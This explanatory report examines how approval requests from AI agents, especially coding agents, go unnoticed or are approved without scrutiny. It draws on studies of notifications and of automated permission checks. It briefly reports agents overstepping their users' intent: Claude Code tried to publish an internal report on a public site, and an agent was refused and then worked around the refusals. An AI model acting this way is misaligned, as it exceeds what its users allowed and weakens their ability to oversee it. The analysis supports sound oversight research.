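# Ignored notifications as a failure of human oversight of AI systems

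## How a request for approval reaches a person, or fails to

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using software, tools or machines. It might book travel, edit a code repository or fill in a spreadsheet. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive, so developers commonly have them stop and ask a person before certain actions. This is one form of human oversight, meaning a person's real ability to see what an AI system is doing and to change or stop it in time. The question is called an approval request, and the banner, sound, badge or phone alert that signals it is a notification. The person who receives it is usually not a trained supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the agent's user has also become its overseer, granting permissions while trying to get other work done.

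Suppose an agent is rebooking a cancelled flight for a user who has told it to ask before spending more than $100 extra. It finds one seat that would get her to a wedding on time, for $400 more than the old fare, and the airline will hold that seat for ten minutes. The agent asks for approval at 2:00, while she is in a meeting with her laptop muted. A banner appears on a screen she isn't looking at and disappears after a few seconds. The hold expires at 2:10. She would have approved the purchase, but she doesn't read the request until 2:35.

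The agent asked for approval when it should have, and the laptop displayed the notification. The user was able to decide, but she didn't know that a decision was needed.

### From request to answer

For the user's answer to count, the agent must issue the request, the software must deliver it to a device, and the user must notice it, understand what it asks, and answer before the response deadline, after which an answer no longer changes the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks oversight down in a similar way. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it. There must also be an action that still works in the situation. Each step takes time, so a user who notices the request late has less time to think about it.

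An agent may never send a request for approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, describes a common design in which the agent runs alone and stops for a person only on particular risk signals, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. If no signal fires, the agent doesn't ask anyone. This is a serious problem, but it differs from an ignored notification, where the agent has asked.

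Some invented numbers show how the losses multiply. Say the software delivers 95% of requests, the user notices half of the delivered ones in time, and she understands and answers 80% of those before the deadline. Each figure is conditional on the step before it, so the chance of a timely answer is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.38.

Out of every 100 requests, 62 go without a timely answer, even though no single step looks disastrous. Perfect delivery would increase the number answered in time only from 38 to 40. Raising the chance that a person notices the request from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to about 68.

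An obvious remedy is escalation, which means repeating an unanswered request more strongly, through another channel or to another person. If the second notification is another banner on the same muted laptop, she will probably miss it for the same reason she missed the first. If it instead had an independent 50% chance of being noticed, the chance of her noticing at least one would be 75%, and the total would rise to 0.57, assuming she still had time to answer.

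### Away, muted, or busy in another window

How much a different channel helps depends on why the user isn't answering. An absent user here means anyone who cannot currently notice a request, even someone sitting at their desk.

A user who is away from the screen won't notice what happens on it while she is away, but a phone alert, a call or a request to somebody else may still get through. Muting stops sounds, and a do-not-disturb setting may hold back banners too, but the user will still see a message that stays on the screen when she next looks. A phone helps only if she hasn't muted that as well. In a meeting she probably has, so a colleague may have to walk in and tell her.

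A user working in another application is in principle the easiest to reach, since she is looking at the screen and may hear the computer's sounds, but her attention is elsewhere. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and observed three people experienced with computer-use agents, which operate a computer through the same on-screen interface a person uses. They found that people often did not check on background agents until long after the agents had finished or got stuck.

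In one study, 30 participants did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and, by design, made errors. The spreadsheets averaged 2.51 errors with an ordinary chat window and 2.32 with a small side window showing text summaries. With Sidekick, the researchers' prototype, the average fell to 1.31. Sidekick's window changed from green through yellow and orange to red as failures mounted. It also offered screenshots and spoken summaries, so the improvement can't be attributed to colour alone, but 21 participants said the colour cues were a clear signal. Some participants overlooked the text entirely while calculating, even though it was on the screen.

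The drawback of stronger signals is that they interrupt the user. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent* that the prominence of a request should depend on the consequences of delay and on what the user is doing. In their desktop prototype, a question from the agent appears at the edge of the workspace without taking keyboard focus, and stays there until the user reads or dismisses it. That seems right for a question about which playlist to use, but it would be too easy to miss for the airline seat.

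The software often can't tell why a user hasn't answered. The user may be at lunch, in a meeting with notifications muted, or absorbed in a manuscript, or may have read the request and still be thinking about it.

### What silence means

Every system that asks a question needs a default on silence, which is what it does when no answer comes. It can wait, refuse, proceed, or move to a safe state. The sensible default depends on what kind of request the agent has made.

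With many approval requests, the agent acts only if the person says yes, so silence withholds permission. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a 2026 design for governing company agents, an approval continues the action, a rejection terminates it, and a timeout either terminates or holds it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes the stricter position that an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Holding is gentler than terminating when a task is open-ended, but not when holding outlasts a deadline. If a seat must be booked by 2:10, for example, holding the request until 2:35 has the same effect as refusing it.

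A request can also mean "I will act unless you stop me." The system gives the person a limited time, called a veto window, to prevent the action, and treats silence as consent. In the flight example, the user would come out of her meeting to find that the system had bought a ticket. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI in software security, allows this only within limits that people have authorised beforehand, and only for reversible actions with bounded consequences. Reversibility matters because a missed veto is tolerable when somebody can undo the action afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback may be impossible for consequential, irreversible actions.

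The third possibility is a takeover request, a demand that the person resume direct control. Suppose the airline's website requires an identity check that the agent cannot complete, and the agent asks the user to take over the browser. Approval isn't enough here, because someone has to complete the check. If the user doesn't respond, control stays with a system that has reached the limit of what it can do, so the designers must decide whether it carries on as best it can, stops, or moves to a safe state. Taking over also requires more of the person than approving does. Gaube and colleagues stress that a safe handover requires enough awareness of the situation, which a user who has just walked out of a meeting doesn't yet have. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

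### Who decides when nobody answers

The argument that connects these cases has four steps.

1. Oversight requires that a person's judgment can affect the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask for four things: the power to make a relevant difference, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The user in the meeting has a working button. What she lacks is the knowledge that now is the time to press it, and on their account she needs both.

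2. An approval request that nobody notices receives no judgment. This is close to a tautology, but it is easy to lose sight of when the log has a tidy entry reading "timed out, proceeding".

3. If the outcome can wait, the loss is delay. DBOS, a company whose software keeps long-running programs alive through restarts, tells developers to expect that a person may take hours or days to respond. Provided the agent really can wait that long, the person's eventual answer still settles the matter. The delay may be costly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an announcement about the AI company's coding agent, concedes that with frequent approval requests a user can't start a large task and walk away. But control stays with the user.

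4. If the outcome cannot wait, the default on silence decides it.

So if nobody answers before the deadline, whoever chose the default decides the outcome. That might be the user, an administrator at her company, or a product designer who has never heard of her. Real deadlines are often softer than the airline's. The seat goes, but a more expensive one remains, so the loss is partly delay and partly a decision made by default.

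One could object that oversight hasn't failed if the user ticked a box last month that said "buy if I don't reply", because she made the decision and the purchase carries out her instruction.

Choosing in advance what happens if nobody responds can be a good exercise of human control. Gaube and colleagues recognise interventions that a policy determines in advance as well as ones that people work out on the spot. They also distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people redesign or recalibrate a system over time. But the user controls a rule, which she chose for a class of cases she could only imagine. When she ticked the box, she did not know about the $400, the wedding, or whatever else would have mattered at 2:00 on the day, and nobody made a judgment about this particular case.

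A stronger version of the objection is that the rule may do better than the person. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check that blocks risky commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which the check blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. A user who saw those numbers could reasonably prefer the automated check to her own attention, but its decisions still wouldn't be hers. A default that applies when she doesn't respond may also include no safety check and just let the action proceed.

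To oversee a rule, a person also needs to know how often it applies. Someone who chooses "proceed on silence" expecting to miss one request in twenty, but who then misses three in five, is letting the system act without her answer far more often than she meant to.

### Requests that people see but do not judge

Unlike the user in the meeting, the human testers in Anthropic's study had the request right in front of them. Their problem was approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. The company's later figure is 97%.

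A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are probably harmless. The study provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, so these rates may understate how often developers would refuse such commands, but that doesn't as easily explain the decline over a session.

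A tired user notices a request but doesn't understand it, while an absent user never notices it. The tired user's quick "yes" looks like oversight in the log, whereas the absent user leaves no answer. Even an attentive user can answer badly. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study of 36 people overseeing agents, found that participants actively tested the code and reviewed its results but missed the particular check that could have revealed a hidden fault. The chance of a sound judgment is therefore lower than the 0.38 calculated earlier, which is only the chance of an answer.

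The two failures also make each other worse. People who get too many requests look for ways to get fewer. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Those figures cover prompts, not notification sounds, but muting a device is even easier, and it silences urgent requests along with trivial ones. In the other direction, requests pile up while a user is away, and people faced with a queue of requests start clicking through without reading them.

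Cutting the number of requests should relieve the fatigue, but it also changes what people do with their time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who was tired of clicking "approve" and now runs three or four sessions in parallel, checking in when he needs to. Auto mode still asks for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and those requests go to someone who has planned his work on the assumption that he won't be asked.

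## Coding agents that wait for permission

A programmer asks a coding agent to upgrade a library in her project, then opens another window to review a colleague's work. The agent edits some files, but after three minutes it needs permission to download a package from the internet, so it stops and asks. Whether she finds out depends on which product she uses and on settings she may never have opened.

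This section covers Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editors Cursor and Kiro (the latter from Amazon), and GitHub Copilot, which runs in Microsoft's editor VS Code and elsewhere. These products differ in which actions require permission. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. It has to ask before going outside those limits, and the user can approve either the single action or that type of action for the rest of the session. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

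### How the signal gets lost on the computer

The agent's question appears in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, or in a chat panel inside the editor. A programmer who is looking at that window or panel needs no further signal.

In Cursor, an orange dot marks the tab of a chat that needs attention, and the editor can also play a sound. In an undated feature request on Cursor's forum, *Push Notifications (Mobile/Desktop) When Agent Needs User Input or Approval*, a user complains that both are easy to miss when Cursor is minimised or the user is in another application. Minimising the window hides the dot, and users won't hear the sound if they have switched it off or are away from the computer. A second user added that it was "very annoying" to come back and find a run had timed out waiting for approval. A staff member replied that desktop notifications already existed,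 but a phone app did not yet.

The operating system shows desktop notifications on top of other windows, so they are visible even when the editor is minimised, but they have to be turned on. In *No alert when agent requires user input*, a forum thread from spring 2026, a Mac user reported that Cursor's alerts had become rare. Staff answered that system notifications were off by default and that updates sometimes reset the setting. The user had the setting on and still got alerts only some of the time, which staff had already called a known problem, with no date for a fix.

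Claude Code's built-in desktop alert works unaided in only three terminal programs, according to Vibe Island's *Claude Code notifications on Mac*, a September 2026 guide from a company that sells a notification tool. Users of other terminals can turn on a beep or build their own alert. Anthropic's instructions for building one, as of July 2026, involve editing a settings file. On a Mac, the alert goes through the built-in Script Editor, and if Script Editor doesn't have permission to show notifications, the command "fails silently". The Mac doesn't prompt the user to grant that permission, so she has to run the command once without seeing an alert, allow Script Editor's notifications in the system settings, and try again. A programmer who skips that test may be worse off than one with no alert, because she will feel free to walk away.

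Codex also leaves some setup to the user. Its terminal version can announce approval requests itself, but in May 2026 OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* showed the option to call an outside notification program as disabled until the user named one. Kiro's *Agent Notifications*, a help page last updated in November 2025, covers "Action Required" alerts for requests such as permission to run shell commands. It advises users who don't see these alerts to check Kiro's settings, the operating system's permissions, Do Not Disturb, and whether Kiro was the focused window at the time.

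That last check reflects a design choice that several products share, which is to notify users only when the product's window isn't focused. The focused window is the one that receives what the user types, and a person typing into a window presumably doesn't need a banner about it. VS Code had notifications for confirmations by September 2025 (*September 2025 (version 1.105)*), and its *AI settings reference* from August 2026 says that by default they appear only when the window isn't focused. Codex's terminal alerts followed the same rule in April 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Agent Notifications*). Cursor's did too on a Mac.

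But window focus is an unreliable sign of attention. A programmer who goes to lunch with the agent's window in front gets no banner, because the software assumes she is still there. In Cursor, someone reading one agent's tab while a second agent waits in another gets only the orange dot. VS Code users can avoid this by choosing "always" in the settings, but then they also get banners about things they are already looking at.

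A person can notice an agent's request and answer it without the answer reaching the agent. In April 2026 a Cursor user, Oleg_Mastriukov, reported in *Accept/Reject buttons won't work from Windows Action Center* that the buttons on the Windows notification did not work. Clicking one usually just closed the notification while the agent went on waiting, so he would have had good reason to think he had answered the request. He could no longer reproduce the fault in the next version, though the answer sometimes took a while to register.

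### What phone alerts added in 2026

None of this reaches a programmer who has left the building. During 2026 three of the companies extended their requests to the phone.

Claude Code came first. Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026) announced alerts for when a task finished or needed a decision, but users had to switch them on. By late November there were two settings, one of them specifically for permission prompts and questions. To get the alerts, a user has to connect the session to Anthropic's Remote Control feature, install the phone app, sign in with the same account, allow notifications on the phone, and enable them in Claude Code. In a company, an administrator may have to allow Remote Control first.

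Anthropic also lists reasons the phone alert may still fail or arrive late. The phone may have dropped off the list of registered devices. An iPhone's Focus modes and notification summaries can suppress or delay the alert, and an Android phone's battery saving can delay it. The computer has to stay on because the session runs there, and the phone only connects to it. Claude Code also skips the phone alert while the user is "typing in or focused on the connected terminal". If a user goes to lunch and leaves the terminal as the front window, this rule could hold back the one alert meant for people who have left.

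Beyond the two switches, users can't set alerts for particular kinds of event. Requests to delete a database and to list a folder would both count as permission prompts, so users can't choose a louder alert for the deletion.

OpenAI put Codex into the ChatGPT phone app as a preview on 14 May, and *Codex Remote GA* (Vaughan, 2026) dates its general release on paid plans to 25 June. The app sends a notification when Codex finishes a task or needs input, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026), and the user can approve commands from the phone. This spares the user a trip back to the desk, which is useful when the answer is a plain yes. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) includes a more demanding example, in which Codex finds two ways to restructure some code while the user is commuting, and she weighs the trade-offs and picks one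 on her phone. This assumes that she looks at her phone and can judge a software design well while commuting.

In July GitHub extended live status displays on phones to Copilot sessions that a user had started elsewhere, such as in a terminal or VS Code. The display can show whether a session is in progress, waiting for user input, idle or finished. Because the status stays visible, it should help someone who checks her phone now and then. The feature needs a fairly recent phone, such as one running Android 16, though older Android versions still get ordinary progress notifications. The first live notification includes a button to turn the feature off.

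Phone alerts help most when the user is away but has her phone with her. Measuring how well people notice them while absorbed in other work would take controlled experiments, and the vendors' announcements don't report any.

### What programmers do with the requests they see

The best recent evidence on how programmers treat permission requests comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, turned the recurring answers into a survey, and recruited 115 more people through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. The survey asked whether respondents had noticed agents requesting permission and ended there for those who said no, which left 107. It seems that the other eight used these agents without ever noticing a request, perhaps because they had prompts switched off.

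Of the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Yet 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. People can care about permissions in general without reading every prompt, but they also like to say they read everything, and the researchers had no logs to check the answers against.

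Most people check requests more carefully when they look risky. About 77% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% for unexpected requests. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and not reading anything.

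This sorting by risk is sensible, but it can begin only after the person opens the request. If she sees only a dot on a tab, she can't tell whether the request is to read a file or delete one.

The survey didn't measure how often people miss permission requests, but respondents' supervision habits give some idea of how many could miss one. About 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, which requires being present. About 52% check the result once the agent has finished, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. Many people evidently supervise differently depending on the task. When they aren't watching, a notification is almost the only way they will learn that the agent has stopped.

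One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session, and it eventually stopped asking and tried another approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. A programmer who hears nothing from her agent may reasonably assume that it doesn't need her input, when it could be waiting on a prompt she hasn't seen or working around her last answer.

### What lost hours lead people to do

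A blocked agent does no damage while it waits, but a minor question can cause a long delay. Claude Code keeps a permission prompt open until someone answers, though some agent software sets a time limit, as one Cursor user discovered.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Anthropic about an agent he started at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to review. If it had stopped at 10:10 to ask permission to run a script, he would have woken to ten minutes of work and a question he could answer in two seconds. At the software company Gusto, work that spanned several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access.

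People who lose a night this way can approve commands in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, which lets the agent run any command that fits a pattern without asking. Some of these rules are narrow and harmless, but Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command outright, and another 43% whose rules cover an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

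Anthropic has made advance approval easier. The April release that added phone alerts also added a command that scans a user's past sessions for common read-only operations and proposes a list of them to approve in advance. Because the list is limited to read-only operations, approving it is much safer than allowing all Python commands.

Anthropic's figures don't show how much of the trend comes from requests that people missed and how much from requests that they saw and were sick of. They record what users set, and a programmer who spent all day clicking "approve" would write the same rule as one who came back from lunch to a stalled run. The stories from Nuro and Gusto make it plausible that stalled work contributes, but they come from customers whom Anthropic chose to feature in promoting the alternative. Nobody has published a count of the hours that agents spend waiting, or of how many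 users change their settings after a long wait, though the vendors presumably have the logs to do it.

Advance approval may also work badly as a safeguard. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. When participants could set standing rules, they chose "ask" for most of them, which postpones the decision to a time when they may be away.

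Salerno and colleagues make a related point about software that learns from past answers. Developers shouldn't treat forty clicks on "allow" as proof that a user wants the same answer next time, because she may have been tired or behind schedule when she clicked.

### Letting a model answer instead

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released features that let a model answer permission requests. OpenAI released Auto-review in April. When Codex needs to cross the sandbox boundary, it still issues an approval request, but the request goes to a separate reviewer agent, which decides and gives a reason. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and a mode with no such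 checks. With Auto-review on, sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval.

Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, began as a research preview on 24 March. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

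Supporters of this change can argue that an automatic check protects people better than a prompt nobody sees, but that depends on what the check is compared with. Going by the rates in Anthropic's study of paid testers, out of 100 commands like the plainly dangerous ones in the study, about 11 would get past auto mode. About 86 would run if the testers were answering the prompts, all 100 would run with prompts bypassed, and none would run while the prompts went unanswered.

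An unseen prompt is safer than automatic screening for as long as it stays unseen, so the argument for screening has to rest on how people respond to the waiting. If they bypass the prompts, as many do, auto mode is far safer than what they would otherwise have. And when the programmer comes back at 8 a.m. to four stalled sessions, she is in much the same position as the testers, and probably in more of a hurry.

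The 89% catch rate somewhat overstates how well the check works, because the commands in that study were so clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than an employee wanted, the check missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the check treats this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A user who read the permission request would be unlikely to make that mistake, because she knows what she meant. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it advises against replacing careful review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

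Anthropic also has data from ordinary use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. This is encouraging, but the two groups may have been doing different work. A Gusto engineer told Anthropic that he switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances to break something important. In addition, a model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are a small and unusual sample.

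Users can still miss requests when screening is automatic. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. If the user is asleep, the agent has to wait. A blocked attempt to publish a report is a much better reason to wait than a folder permission, and there will be fewer such requests, but the user still needs a notification that works.

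### Requests on the agent's terms

In August 2026 Mitchell and two co-authors argued that the problem is more fundamental than alerts and settings. They write that current agents, by design, show their processing "on their own terms", whereas effective oversight would start from what a person needs in order to understand and stay focused. Their description of current agents comes from earlier work by Passi, one of the co-authors.

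The argument is roughly that the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a user with her own work to do can read them. At each approval she is supposed to recall what the agent is trying to do, judge the command as an expert would and foresee side effects. But most requests are routine, and routine decisions prompt the quick, habitual thinking that psychologists call System 1. People don't switch easily from that to slow deliberation in the middle of a task, so they judge the one request that needs careful thought as quickly as the rest.

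Their evidence concerns people who are present but tired or overloaded. The point applies at least as well to people who are absent. A permission request arrives when the agent reaches the command, regardless of whether the programmer is free. She can choose to get an alert, but the agent's progress still determines when it arrives. The request is also about a command, while she cares about whether her project will still work.

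According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan usually comes near the start, while the user is still paying attention, and concerns something they have a view on. But inattention can't explain the whole gap, since people also reject plans over matters of taste, and most commands are fine.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies but don't discuss which of them help when the user is away. Some would make things worse. For example, asking the user what evidence would change her mind before she approves makes her think more if she is present, but only prolongs the wait if she isn't. Batch review would help, as long as she can undo the steps in between. The agent completes a sensible unit of work and presents all of it together, so she returns to one decision instead of missing ten. Sharing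 long-running tasks among several people in shifts would also help, though a programmer working alone has nobody to hand over to.

The paper considers the objection that these are tooling problems, which better explanations and richer logs will solve. It replies that better tools are necessary, but no interface can fully cure the fatigue of a long session. The objection is stronger for missed requests. An alert that fails silently because of a permission the user never knew about is an ordinary software defect, and a test message during set-up would expose it. Showing the live status on the user's phone is also a tooling improvement.

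Tools can't do much to reach a programmer who is asleep with her phone muted, and few people would want to be woken to approve a package download. Asking her earlier would help more. If the agent had listed the commands it expected to need before it started, she could have approved the download while she was still at her desk. She couldn't have approved commands that the agent only discovered it needed while she was asleep.

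## Experiments on people who are busy elsewhere or have muted their devices

Approval in advance covers only what an agent can foresee, so some requests will always arrive while the user is doing something else. Evidence on how likely users are to notice them comes from a few 2026 studies of people working alongside AI agents, and from a longer line of research, mostly from the 2010s, on how people respond to phone notifications. The phone studies don't involve AI products, but they measure human attention, which has presumably changed less since then than the software has.

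### The Sidekick experiment

The closest thing to a controlled test is the Sidekick experiment, which Chang and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2026. They recruited 30 people, with an average age of 22.6, through posts at their institution and had each play a teaching assistant with a deadline.

The participants had to solve sums in a browser, such as adding two-digit numbers, and copy students' scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. They could leave the spreadsheet to an agent, which worked in a window behind the browser. The researchers had told the agent to make two random errors in every column.

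A correct sum earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. In the spreadsheet, a correct entry earned three points, a blank earned nothing and a wrong entry lost 12. Correcting one of the agent's errors was therefore worth 15 points, as much as 15 sums. If the agent filled all 48 cells and nobody corrected its six planted errors, the sheet would score

42 × 3 − 6 × 12 = 54,

compared with 144 for a perfect one. The researchers tuned the penalty in pilot studies. When it was smaller, people overlooked the errors, and when it was larger, they didn't want to use the agent. So the results describe people with a strong reason to check, although their pay didn't depend on their scores.

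Each participant worked through eight sessions of eight minutes. In the first and last they did both jobs by hand. In the six between, they had the agent's help and used each of three displays twice, in an order that varied from person to person:

- With chat only, the agent's messages appeared in a chat window behind the browser, so participants had to switch windows to read them.
- The text display added a small window that stayed visible beside the sums, with short summaries of what the agent was doing. Its colour never changed.
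- Sidekick's small window had summaries too, along with a screenshot and a colour that changed when the agent ran into trouble. When participants went back to the spreadsheet, Sidekick could replay the agent's steps with a spoken summary. While they watched the agent work, they also heard its reasoning and saw its clicks marked on the screen.

| Average per session | By hand | Chat only | Text display | Sidekick |
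|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Errors remaining in the spreadsheet | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.34 | 11.70 | 12.48 |
| Seconds spent monitoring per switch | – | 12.78 | 10.45 | 8.63 |

Sidekick's users left about half as many errors as people who had only chat, and their scores on the sums were not significantly different. The displays also did not differ significantly in how often people switched tasks or how long they spent monitoring the agent. Sidekick's users seem to have put in about the same effort, so they may have left fewer errors because they looked at better moments or worked out more quickly what had gone wrong.

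The evidence for an advantage in total score over plain chat was weaker (p = 0.079). Some participants found Sidekick distracting. One preferred the chat because it was simpler, and would have liked a plain colour cue on demand instead.

### Why the text display failed

People using the text display left nearly as many errors as those using the chat, even though they could see the display without leaving their sums. Their total scores were not significantly better than those of people working by hand.

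Part of the trouble was that people could see the window but had to stop working to take in what it said. One participant couldn't take in the text while working out a sum. Another needed extra time to read each summary and figure out whether anything was wrong.

The unchanging colour may have done more harm. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". A steady, pleasant-looking window gives a person a reason not to check on the agent, whereas someone with only a hidden chat window knows she has no idea what the agent is doing and goes to look. The text display's users switched tasks a little less often than the chat users, which fits this explanation, though the difference wasn't significant. A programmer whose desktop alert has silently stopped working also has a reason not to check.

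The colour cues, which most participants found clear, probably helped most when the agent got stuck. The screenshots and replays may have done more to expose the planted errors, because Sidekick changed colour only after repeated failures. After each action, an AI model compared screenshots from before and after and judged whether the action had worked. The window turned yellow after more than three failures in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, at which point Sidekick paused the agent. Under this rule, two wrong scores scattered through a column of 16 would leave the window green. A version with colour alone would be easy to test.

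The experiment is also weaker evidence about absent users than the error counts suggest. Participants switched tasks roughly every 40 seconds. They were at the computer throughout, they knew that the agent made mistakes, and no session lasted longer than eight minutes. They also had to spot errors, whereas a person with an approval request has to notice a question and answer it before a deadline. Sidekick looks useful for someone who is busy but intends to monitor the agent. An experiment with 30 mostly young people doing arithmetic can't show whether it would get the attention of someone two hours into writing a grant application.

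### Leaving for a minute

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) includes people who really do leave the agent's window. The researchers studied what they call micro-waits, the seconds or minutes when an agent is working and its user has nothing to do. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day.

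The interviewees couldn't predict how long a wait would last. One said the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often stayed and watched, which sometimes let them catch a mistake but mostly felt like wasted time. One interviewee reported missing the end of a run "all the time" despite looking out for it.

Eleven interviewees had switched to another work task during a wait, and seven had turned to their phones or social media. The other task often absorbed them for longer than they had intended, and one said opening Twitter was "the worst". These are recollections from half-hour interviews, so they don't show how many minutes people lost. They do suggest why a user's plan to check back in a minute is a poor substitute for a notification, since she can leave fully expecting to return in time and still stay away too long.

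The same researchers then gave 16 people tasks to do with agents, such as building a small web tool or generating video clips, and logged what happened during 119 waits. With an ordinary interface, participants left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs. The median wait was 76 seconds. While waiting, one participant texted a partner, shopped for a gift, checked work messages, caught up on email and reviewed a calendar. Another picked up a phone instead of changing tabs, to keep the agent in view.

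Six participants said another drawback of leaving was having to keep remembering to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. Pu and colleagues argue that people waiting for agents are keeping watch over two things at once, whereas in the standard account of interruption a person sets one task aside, does another and then has difficulty resuming the first. A reliable alert would relieve people of some of this monitoring, because they would not need to keep checking on an agent they trusted to alert them.

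Their remedy was to give people a reason to stay. Sidecar (a separate project from Sidekick) is a side chat next to the agent's own chat. It lists decisions that the agent has made without being told, and users can ask questions or draft their next instruction there while they wait. With Sidecar, people left the tab in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time in other tabs. Several noticed that the agent had finished because they were still on the page. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. The approach also seems ill-suited to a three-hour task, since the main attraction of using an agent for long tasks is that the user can go away.

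### What muting a phone does

A phone is the obvious way to reach a human overseer who is away, but she may have muted it. The research on muted phones is more reassuring than one might expect, though also less clear-cut.

*An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) logged 6,854 notifications on the Android phones of 15 people during one week in early 2013. About 46% arrived with the sound on, 42% in vibrate mode and 12% in silent mode. People viewed notifications fastest in vibrate mode. The researchers found no evidence that people were slower in silent mode than with the sound on.

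The paper gives median delays by type of notification, not by ringer mode. The medians ranged from 3.5 minutes for weekend messages to 27.7 minutes for weekend email. The researchers dropped 12 of the 27 people who started because they didn't meet the study's strict requirements, which included a daily diary, so the final sample was probably more conscientious than most phone users.

*My Phone and Me* (2016), a study of 20 Android users, has figures for each mode. An app recorded 10,372 notifications over about two months in 2015. It counted a notification as seen when the owner next unlocked the phone. The times below leave out notifications that arrived while the phone was in use. The app also showed people some of the notifications they had dealt with and asked whether they had noticed the alert when it arrived.

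| Phone setting | Average time until seen | Alerts people said they hadn't noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 7 min 20 s | 14.6% |
| Vibrate | 3 min 21 s | 15.4% |
| Sound | 5 min 57 s | 23.8% |
| Sound and vibrate | 4 min 50 s | 21.1% |

Responses were again fastest on vibrate, but this time they were significantly slower on silent phones than on the rest. The two results are less contradictory than they look. The earlier study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only about 840 of its notifications reached a silent phone. The later result may be less certain than reported, because the analysis treats thousands of notifications from only 20 people as independent data points.

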